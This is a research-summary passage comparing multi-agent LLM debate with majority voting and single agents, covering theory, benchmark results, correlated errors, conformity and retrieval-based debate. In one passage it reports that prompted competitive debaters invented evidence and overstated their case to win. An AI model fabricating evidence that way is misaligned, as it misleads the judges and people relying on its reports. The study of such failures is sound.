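Voting amplifies whichever answer the agents tend to give. If the model reads filings like Harrow's correctly only 40 percent of the time, adding more answers to the vote makes a wrong decision more likely.

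With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Choi and colleagues proved that it only has to be the most likely one. Let Δ be the difference in probability between the right answer and the runner-up, and *K* the number of options. If *N* is greater than *K*/Δ², the vote is right with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−*N* × (Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²)

This guarantee approaches 1 as agents are added, but it is loose. With three options and a difference of 0.2, it applies only to groups of more than 75 agents, far more than anyone uses in a debate.

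The calculation depends heavily on independence, and an average score does not show whether errors are independent. A model that scores 70 percent on a test may have a 70 percent chance of being right on every question, and then a vote among 11 answers raises accuracy to 92 percent. Or it may always be right on 70 percent of the questions and always wrong on the rest, and then a vote changes nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between. If three such agents answered alike on half the questions and independently on the other half, their majority would be right 74.2 percent of the time. A builder can tell which case applies by running the same questions several times.

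### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also proved a theorem about debate, using a simplified model in which an agent assigns a positive weight to each possible answer. The probability that it gives an answer equals that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws its answer probabilities.) After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer. Its belief in the right answer is that answer's share of the total weight.

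Under this model, an agent's expected belief in the right answer after a round of debate equals its belief before it. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but on average stays where it started.

In this example, three identical agents each have a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability 0.7. The table shows the possible first-round results, with chances in percent. The last column gives the chance that most of the agents' revised answers are right.

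| Right first answers | Chance | New belief in the right answer | New majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3 | 10/13 = 76.9 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 44.1 | 9/13 = 69.2 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 18.9 | 8/13 = 61.5 | 67.0 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 7/13 = 53.8 | 55.8 |
| Weighted average | | 70.0 | 78.0 |

The general proof follows the same steps. Let *p* be the agent's belief in the right answer, *S* its total weight and *n* the number of answers it reads. The right answer starts with weight *pS*. If the agents it reads hold the same belief on average, *np* of their answers should be right, so the right answer's expected weight becomes *pS* + *np*. The total weight becomes *S* + *n*. The expected new belief is therefore

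(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

The theorem is about each agent's belief, but the majority decides the final answer. In the example, the majority is right 78.0 percent of the time after a round of debate, slightly less than the 78.4 percent without one, because the agents have all read the same answers and their errors are no longer independent. If they held their first views less firmly, with weights of 1.4 and 0.6, the figure would fall to 75.8 percent.

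Real debates break several of the theorem's assumptions. For example, the simplified agents only count answers, but real agents also read the arguments. If one debater points out Harrow's warehouse sale, the others can check the filing, and a true claim should pass that check more often than a false one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the theorem alongside a rival theory in which a single response that strongly fits the truth raises expected accuracy in the next round. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) similarly treats peers' responses as noisy evidence that can move an agent towards the truth.

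The simplified agents also give every peer the same weight and do not check anything themselves. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to more confident peers and confidence is even mildly informative. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent also privately critiques what it has read. Belief in the right answer rises if the critique favours that answer, and the paper's method trains models to produce such critiques. The proof about the simplified agents also requires each agent to share the average belief of those it reads. That holds for identical agents that all read one another, but it can fail when the agents are different models or read only some of their peers.

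All of these arguments that debate improves accuracy depend on something that separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model finds the wrong arguments more persuasive, or follows its peers, the same mathematics predicts a decline. Choi and colleagues describe accuracy in their experiments as essentially flat from round to round. That was true on medical questions, but on formal logic the average accuracy of five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 49.4 percent after the first round to 40.5 percent after the fifth. On arithmetic, a single copy working alone scored 81.4 percent, while the five copies averaged 54.0 percent after one round, so the first exchange probably lowered accuracy, which the theorem does not predict.

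### Debate against a vote

Three studies compare debate directly with voting. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of each of two small models on seven sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models from 2024, normally allowing six calls per question. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) compared methods at similar estimated computing times. They used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The table gives accuracy in percent. In its results for the first two studies, "debate" means the method of Du and colleagues with two rounds.

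| Study | Model and questions | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven sets | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, average of seven sets | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, general knowledge (MMLU) | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, competition mathematics (MATH) | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
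| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | 64.3 | 68.7 | 70.0 |

In the first two rows, the vote beat debate while using 5 calls per question instead of 15. Qwen did worse with debate only because of arithmetic and school mathematics, where the vote was far ahead. On the other five sets, debate averaged 1.3 points more than the vote. With Llama, the vote was 1.4 points ahead on those five sets. Each set had only 100 to 300 questions, so differences this small mean little.

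Choi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon right answers. They froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, which requires knowing the right answer in advance. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 82.9 percent with freezing and 70.8 percent without it. They also tested two methods that don't require knowing the right answer and use the majority's answer as a guide instead, for example by having agents keep an answer that matches it. These methods raised debate to 76.3 percent at best, slightly below the 76.9 percent that a simple vote reached without debate.

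Zhang and colleagues compared each debate method with a single answer from a model reasoning step by step. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, no debate method was significantly better in more than 20 percent of cases. Some methods, including one in which a "devil" opposes an "angel" before a judge, corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones. The method of Du and colleagues corrected fewer wrong answers and overturned fewer right ones. AgentVerse scored 85.6 percent on programming, against 78.1 percent for a single answer, but it also ran the programs and showed the agents the results, which the single agent did not have.

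Debate's clearest advantage over voting at equal budget is 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, or 13 questions out of 1,000. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, though the difference is somewhat more certain than that suggests because both methods answered the same questions. However, the comparison uses each method's best configuration, and debate has more chances of a lucky result because both the number of agents and the number of rounds can vary.

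Mixture-of-agents, a method related to debate, did better than debate in the same study, scoring 71.4 percent, 2.7 points above the vote. Several models answer, a second layer of models writes new answers based on the first, and after a few layers one model writes the final answer. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that this method scales better because each layer receives only the previous layer's answers, whereas their debaters receive the whole discussion.

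### Debate against one agent that thinks longer

One agent could also use the same budget to reason for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, capped the number of reasoning tokens each system could use and tested four models on questions that require linking several facts. In their debate, two agents answer and criticise each other, and an aggregator decides. They also tested a group of independent agents, but a judge model picked the final answer instead of a majority vote. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

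| Cap on reasoning tokens | One agent | Debate | Independent agents and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

A cap of 100 tokens leaves too little room for useful reasoning. Above that, a single agent did best on average, though only by a little at the largest budget. Debate did better with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the harder set of questions, where it scored 47.0 percent at 5,000 tokens against 41.9 for a single agent. Asking the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5 percent, which cut debate's lead from 5.1 points to 1.5.

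Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* all the text available to one agent, and *M* the messages that a group of agents writes from that text. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Messages written from a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text does. An agent that used *C* perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a group relying on *M*.

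Real models do not use the text they are given perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that passed its results along a chain did better than a single agent. With 30 percent replaced, the single agent still did better. The team did not debate, so this is only indirect evidence for debate. The inequality also assumes that the single agent has all the information the group has. If one debater retrieves Harrow's filing and another only the press release, the first can tell the second something that was not in the second's prompt.

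### Debates with a different goal

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute the weak results to the goals that prompts give debaters. They compared three versions of debate. In competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned verdict before a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, the agents work towards agreement. In their own collaborative version, each agent supplies evidence the other has missed and concedes correct points.

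The task was to find errors in answers written by GPT-4, which resembles checking another agent's analysis of Harrow. The score, F2, combines precision *P*, the share of flagged answers that did contain an error, with recall *R*, the share of all errors found:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

The formula gives recall more weight, so false alarms lower a system's score only slightly. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0 and Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 77.3. In the debate setups, the two models debated each other and GPT-4o-mini also served as judge. Competitive debate scored 62.1, consensus-seeking debate 82.1 and collaborative debate 83.5.

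Competitive debaters invented evidence and overstated their case. An agent that gains only by winning has no reason to make its messages informative, so the judge may learn nothing from them. Irving and colleagues wanted to train debaters until honesty became the winning strategy, but these models were only prompted. Consensus-seeking debaters instead dropped disagreements that would have helped the judge.

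Collaborative debate also beat voting at an equal token budget. With about 14,700 tokens, it outscored a vote among 14 answers from either model alone, and a vote that drew on both models levelled off at about 82 even with 28 calls. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, but the gain may not come from argument alone. The collaborative version includes a program that checks whether quotations match the source word for word, and the two debaters were different models, which can help in itself. A weak partner can also lower the score. GPT-4o-mini fell to 79.4 when paired with Mistral Small, which scored 62.4 alone.

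The collaborative design skips the debate when the agents' first answers agree. A trading system could likewise run a debate only when its agents disagree about a trade. It would miss errors that all the agents share, but a debate would be unlikely to expose those anyway.

### Groups of agents on financial analysis

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested groups of agents on tasks that require tools and many steps. They ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The table gives average success rates in percent for three of the benchmarks. An orchestrator is an agent that hands out work to the others and combines their results.

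| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Planning in the game Minecraft | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| Separate agents, results joined together | about 55 | 17.0 | 44.4 |
| Debate among peers | 60.9 | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Orchestrator | 63.1 | 28.2 | 50.6 |

Debate raised success on financial analysis by 26 points. Separate agents that never communicated gained about 20 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from having several agents search at once. Communication between agents added about 6 points. In Kim and colleagues' example of a successful run, the agents divided the work and had little need to argue. One studied regulation and news, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations.

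The study cannot settle whether debate beats a vote, because a program joined the separate agents' outputs without taking a vote. The budgets also seem to have been unequal. Kim and colleagues report the same average number of reasoning tokens for every arrangement, yet they report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for one agent and 23.9 for debate. The overall success rates were almost the same, so debate must have used nearly three times as many tokens.

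Every group of agents did badly at planning because each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a Minecraft wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A group assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, though neither task needed its own agent, and used up its budget on messages. In a trading decision, agents can read the filing, the news and the price history in parallel, but choosing the size of a position depends on all three.

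Kim and colleagues estimate from all 260 combinations that extra agents stop helping once one agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. This is only a rough guide, since debate raised the success rate on office tasks from 62.9 percent with one agent to 66.4 percent. But if the estimate holds for finance, much of the gain from extra agents may already be gone, because the best model on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* scored well above 45 percent by May 2026.

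### Why the results differ

Some early successes for debate came from weak baselines. Choi and colleagues tested debate and a simple vote on the same school mathematics questions, using two ways of extracting the final answer from a model's response. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' work, debate scored 75.3 percent and the vote 67.0 percent. When they told each agent to state its answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 percent and the vote 94.0 percent. The earlier method had missed some correct answers and marked them wrong, which lowered the vote's score more than debate's.

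The result also depends on how the single agent is prompted. In 34 of 45 comparisons using GPT-4o-mini, Zhang and colleagues found that debate methods beat a single agent that answered directly. The debate methods mostly lost when the single agent was prompted to reason step by step. If a study compares debate only with direct answers, any gain it finds may therefore come from the added reasoning rather than from the debate.

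Harder questions leave more room for improvement. Wunderlich and colleagues had the model answer every question 20 times and grouped the questions by how often it was right. Averaged over all the methods, including voting, using 15 to 20 times as much computation raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy questions, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones. Debate could have a particular advantage on hard questions, because a vote discards a right answer that only one agent finds, while in a debate the other agents may recognise it as right. This would fit debate's leads on MATH, MMLU-Pro and Gemini's harder questions.

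Difficulty does not fully explain when debate helps, because results vary even within one test. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), debate always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On the same test, Choi and colleagues found that debate beat the vote among copies of Qwen, 85.7 percent to 83.0 percent, but lost by 5 points among copies of Llama.

The best method also depends on how much computation is available. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend a vote when the limit is at most three times the computation needed for one answer. The vote stopped improving at about ten answers, so other methods have more room to help when more computation is available. When they used more computation for debate, adding agents improved results up to four agents, but the best results never needed more than two rounds.

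A better model often helps more than either method. With Llama 3.1 8B, no method reached 53 percent on MMLU-Pro, while the 70B version scored 64.3 percent with a single answer, using less computation than the 8B model's most elaborate set-up. Nearly all the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. Models that reason at length before answering may already do some of the checking that debate divides among agents. Tran and Kiela tested several generations of Gemini with no cap on reasoning. Newer versions improved both the single agent and a team of agents working in sequence, but the team never gained a consistent lead.

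## Why debating models agree on wrong answers, and what preserves disagreement

Premise 4, that the agents' mistakes stay different enough for debate to expose them, can fail in two ways. The agents may all start with the same mistake because they learned from similar data or read the same document. They may also start with different answers and then conform, as when an agent that noticed the warehouse sale stops mentioning it because two others favor buying. A builder can reduce shared mistakes by using different models or documents, while conformity depends on what the agents show each other and how they respond.

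### Mistakes shared from the start

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, so 98.4 percent overstates the group's knowledge.

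Using more accurate models does not prevent agreement on wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and more accurate pairs did so more often. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection between them, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

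Forecasting is closer to trading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Unlikely events make some correlation unavoidable because they surprise every sensible forecaster, but this is true of people too.

A formula from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, gives an idea of the cost. Suppose *N* estimates are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

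*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasts are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and adding more forecasts can't raise that number above 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three forecasts are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and the limit is 5. The formula describes averaging, but agents that make the same error bring just as little independent information to a debate.

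Shared mistakes also seem to cause most failed debates. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. In 17, the right answer came up but the aggregator missed it. By this count, fewer than 18 failed because an agent with the right answer gave in to a wrong consensus, since the remaining 18 also include debates that decayed into repetition or badly formatted answers. But the sorting took judgement, and agents can reinforce an error that only one of them started with, so the 65 may include some of these cases too.

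### Counting corrections and corruptions

A debate changes some answers from wrong to right (corrections) and others from right to wrong (corruptions). In this invented example, ten agents each answer ten questions about company filings, and the table sorts their 100 answers by whether each was right before and after a round of debate.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 54 | 6 | 60 |
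| Wrong before | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The round corrected 12 wrong answers and corrupted 6 right ones, so accuracy rose from 60 to 66 percent. It would also have risen to 66 percent with 20 corrections and 14 corruptions. Examples of corrected answers alone therefore don't show whether debate helps.

The same behaviour can help a weak group and harm a strong one. In the example, debate corrected 30 percent of the wrong answers and corrupted 10 percent of the right ones. If 90 of the 100 answers had been right at the start, those rates would have produced 3 corrections and 9 corruptions, and accuracy would have fallen to 84 percent. Let *a* be the accuracy before the round, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* the share of right answers corrupted. Then

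change in accuracy = *c*(1 − *a*) − *ka*

which is zero when *a* = *c*/(*c* + *k*), or 75 percent in the example. Above that level, another round at the same rates lowers accuracy.

Studies differ on whether debating agents more often change wrong answers to right ones (corrections) or right answers to wrong ones (corruptions). Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open-weight models, mostly small ones. Corrections made up 7.6 percent of their cases and corruptions 4.0 percent, a net gain of 3.6 points. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, corruptions outnumbered corrections. A net gain need not come from the debate, because an agent may correct itself when it reconsiders the question on its own.

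### Peers compared with a second look

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of reading peers' responses from the effect of having a chance to revise. Groups of ten copies of a small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In ordinary debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning. In a second version, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems. In a third, each agent saw only its own previous answer. All three versions ended with a vote among the ten agents.

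The table gives accuracy in percent. GSM-Hard contains school math problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
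| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Agents revising alone did at least as well as debating agents in every test, even on GSM-Hard, where debate did much better than a single answer. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone. The differences for Llama could easily be due to chance. Qwen did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading its peers' work on the problem it was solving. The unrelated text may have contained useful arithmetic, and it offered no answer to copy.

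The table leaves out Ministral's result on GSM-Hard, 20.7 percent with debate and 48.3 percent alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the drop to a limit of 350 tokens per answer. Reading other agents' answers made Ministral's own answers longer, and the limit cut many of them off before the final line. Long debates also caused trouble for Ferreira and colleagues, overflowing the space available for the prompt and leaving agents no room to answer. Debate first appeared to trail a vote by 1.8 points, but the gap disappeared when they reran the affected debates with more space. Length limits may also explain some of the poor results for debate elsewhere.

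Debate also made the groups look more certain than their accuracy justified. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1 percent of Qwen agents agreed after debate, compared with 81.7 percent after revising alone, although debate was less accurate. Their average stated confidence was 95 percent, but only 60 percent of their answers were right. A trading agent's owner should therefore not take a unanimous decision to buy as a sign that buying is safe.

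Much of this agreement came from agents following the majority. Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5 percent of the time, and 77.2 percent of the time when they could see only two peers. These figures include cases where the majority was right, so they overstate conformity in the strict sense.

### Majorities and weak partners

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) measured how often agents break away from a wrong majority. The agents solved logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. They had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. The agents debated one player at a time, then decided whether to change their answer for that player.

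An agent that started in a correct majority was still right after the debate more than 97 percent of the time, but one that started in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the right answer in 34.4 percent of these cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6 percent. Overturning a wrong majority contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change, but was fairly uncommon.

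Debate still brought large gains on these puzzles. The share of four-player puzzles solved rose from 17.3 percent in a vote on the first answers to 69.3 percent after debate, and the share of eight-player puzzles solved rose from 3.3 to 36.0 percent. Agents could check each claim about a player against the statements in the puzzle, which the agents in the martingale theorem cannot do. The gains are weaker evidence of how debate compares with other methods. The first vote was an easy baseline, since the average agent working alone solved 35.3 percent of the four-player puzzles, twice as many as the vote. The debaters also answered many more times, and GPT-5, a stronger model, broke ties.

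Debating with a weak model can reduce accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* compared a vote on three agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. The table shows accuracy in percent on general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 percent, Llama 3.1 8B 55.6 percent and Mistral 7B 34.0 percent.

| Group | MMLU, first vote | MMLU, after debate | GSM8K, first vote | GSM8K, after debate |
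|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 61.6 | 57.8 | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 51.8 | 43.6 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 82.8 | 80.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| One of each | 57.8 | 63.4 | 86.8 | 90.2 |

After debate, a group of two Llama copies and Mistral scored about 8 points lower on MMLU and 7 lower on mathematics. But three copies of Llama also lost nearly 4 points on each test, so Mistral, the weaker model, accounts for only about half the loss. Mistral did much less harm in a group with two copies of GPT-4o-mini. The group with one of each model gained from debate on both tests, but its 63.4 percent on MMLU was 19 points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

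Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. The study also tested a prompt that promised agents a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise it, but they did not abandon right answers noticeably less often, and in many cases did so more often.

Newer models may have the opposite problem of rarely changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 political and social questions. Agents expressed strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies when prompted to seek common ground, but in only 10 to 19 percent when prompted to test each other's positions. Yet in every type of group, agents ended with the option they started with in 92 to 97 percent of comparisons.

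Qian could not measure accuracy because these questions had no right answers, and agents may change their minds more readily when an argument rests on a fact they can check. Still, a heated transcript doesn't show that the agents considered each other's arguments. If none changes its answer, the decision is the same as a vote on their first answers but costs much more to reach.

### Groups of different models

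The most obvious remedy for shared mistakes is to combine different models. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 80 groups of three models from different families. Each group debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The researchers compared each debate with a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4 percent on average, and voting scored 89.4 percent. Voting also scored 0.9 points higher on a second set of questions.

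Mixing models preserved useful disagreement. Mixed groups overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for groups of identical models. But voting benefits from the same variety without any debate. Among identical models, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting to produce the same number of answers, so a comparison at equal token counts would probably favour voting even more.

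In larger groups, where four different models filled five places, debate did about as well as a vote among 15 answers. Debate clearly won only once, by 2.8 points on general knowledge, in groups with two copies of their weakest model. Since the study made 20 such comparisons, this win may be due to chance.

Mixed groups can do much better than their best member. In 19 cases, a debating group of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. In these cases, debate added 13.5 points on average and the vote added 16.4. But variety did not make up for weak members. Groups of three strong models averaged 93.7 percent and groups of three weak ones 75.6, with the other combinations in between. This may be why the 15-model vote on Colombian law did worse than the best single model.

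Li and colleagues also found that mixing models mainly protects against choosing a bad one. In standard debates on text questions, mixed groups averaged 72.9 percent, the same as the best groups of identical models, while the worst groups of identical models scored 63.6 percent. Mixing helps a builder who does not know which model will do best on financial filings, but a vote among the models would offer the same protection.

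Some earlier evidence for mixed groups did not include a vote for comparison. Zhang, Cui and colleagues had agents draw on both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. According to *PACE* (2026), mixing the two models beat using only the better one in three of four debate methods.

Training agents for debate may help where mixing does not. *Learning from Self-Debate*, which trains models to critique what they read, tested groups of five agents based on two small Qwen models. A mixed group with ordinary training averaged 52.4 percent after debate. The paper reports higher scores for every mixed group that included agents trained for debate, up to 56.9 percent. However, the highest-scoring group used only the larger model, so training explains only part of the gap between 52.4 and 56.9 percent.

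### Different starting points and stated confidence

Builders can also try to make copies of one model reason differently. The simplest way is to vary the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, but Ferreira and colleagues found that this made no measurable difference to a vote. Another way is to give each agent a persona, such as a cautious analyst. In their tests on small models, three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three sets of questions. Very different personas did less harm, but the agents still did better without personas. Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as mathematician and lawyer, and voting still mostly did as well as debate.

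In tests by Li and colleagues, assigning each agent its own method of reasoning beat ordinary debate and voting on questions about images, but did worse than both on text questions. On text, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.9 percent with assigned methods, 68.7 with ordinary debate and 68.2 with a vote among five answers. On images, InternVL3-14B scored 54.8 percent with assigned methods, 52.6 with debate and 50.5 with the vote. Agents using different methods may pick out different details of an image, although this design also used more model calls than the vote. Ordering one agent to oppose another did worst on text, at 60.1 percent with GPT-4o-mini.

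Disagreement that arises on its own is a better sign. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, groups whose first answers had no clear majority finally got 8.5 percentage points more roles right than similar groups that had one. This correlation doesn't show that deliberately creating disagreement would bring the same benefit.

Small models' stated confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so it gives agents little help in deciding whom to believe. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, Qwen agents with right answers on MMLU-Hard were 4.2 percentage points more confident than those with wrong answers when they revised alone, and only 1.4 points more confident after debate.

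Nguyen and colleagues instead calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, and showed these scores to the other agents. Across four small models, showing the scores changed average accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.1 points compared with ordinary debate. Debate with the scores was 1.5 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers with one model, and 6.8 points less accurate with another. Passing on only the most confident half of the messages gave results ranging from 3.7 points better than ordinary debate to 7.5 points worse. Wu and colleagues found no significant benefit from letting agents see each other's stated confidence.

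### Passing on only the messages that disagree

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is to change which messages agents receive. After each round, another model reads all the answers and lists the agents whose messages differ most from each other and from the majority. Software then passes on those messages word for word, along with their confidence scores and the result of the last vote. Suppose two agents want to buy Harrow and a third mentions the warehouse. The two buyers would receive only the third agent's message, without the repeated argument for buying.

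The table gives average accuracy in percent on six sets of questions, for groups of four copies of one model.

| Model | Vote on first answers | Ordinary debate | Debate with selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

Selecting messages beat the vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points, but the comparison favours debate. The vote counted four answers, while debate produced eight more over two rounds and also needed a model to select the messages. Nguyen and colleagues also reported the better-scoring round for the debate methods.

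It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from disagreement. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.3 percent with ordinary debate, 79.7 percent when the selecting model kept messages that disagreed, and 73.0 percent when it kept similar messages. So most of the improvement did not depend on choosing messages that disagreed. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so it is unknown whether selecting messages would beat a vote among different models.

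## Combining retrieval with debate in question answering, medicine and law

Copies of one model can also disagree because they have read different documents. A builder who combines retrieval with debate has to decide which agent sees which evidence, and there are three main ways to assign the evidence.

One way to combine retrieval with debate is to give each debater a different document to argue from. For Harrow, one agent would hold the press release, another the filing and a third a news article. A forged or outdated document then misleads only one agent at first. This protects less if the documents depend on each other, such as when the article repeats the press release. An agent also can't combine facts from two documents until it reads another agent's message.

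Debaters can instead argue about what to search for and whether the results are sufficient. One debater might object that nothing retrieved so far covers one-time gains, which would prompt a search for the table that ranked sixth. But this only works if at least one debater notices that something is missing.

Finally, all the debaters can read the same passages and argue about what they mean. This setup is the closest to the debates described so far. An error in the passages reaches every debater.

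Sharing evidence can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose that each agent has a 10 percent chance of receiving misleading evidence, which always leads to a wrong answer, and that an agent with good evidence is right 80 percent of the time. If each agent's evidence is misleading independently of the others', a majority of three is right 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent if they share the same evidence. With 11 agents, the figures are 94.2 and 89.0 percent. With shared evidence, accuracy cannot exceed 90 percent, however many agents vote.

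### One document for each debater

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) introduced MADAM-RAG, a system that gives each debater one document. They illustrate it with the question "In which year was Michael Jordan born?" and four documents. The first gives the basketball player's birth year as 1963. The second is about a Berkeley professor of the same name, born in 1956. The third wrongly gives the player's birth year as 1998. The fourth describes the player's early career, including a college championship in 1982, but gives no birth year. A good answer lists 1963 and 1956 and leaves out 1998.

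1. Answer separately. Four copies of one model each receive the question and one document. They answer 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown", each with an explanation.
2. Combine. An aggregator model reads the answers and explanations but not the documents. It recognises that 1963 and 1956 belong to different people, so both can be right. The years 1963 and 1998 belong to the same player, so one must be wrong. It lists 1963 and 1956 and explains why.
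3. Revise. Each agent rereads its own document together with the aggregator's answer and explanation, and keeps or changes its own answer. The agent that answered 1998 finds no support for that year outside its document.
4. Stop. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. The aggregator's last answer is final.

A majority vote would fail here because each year has one supporter and a vote can return only one answer. The aggregator can instead use the explanations. The fourth document helps to rule out 1998, since a player born that year could not have won a championship in 1982. But the aggregator may also have learned the player's birth year in training, and it could not have learned a company's new results that way. The example is an illustration, not a test result, and the aggregator's prompt includes it as a model solution.

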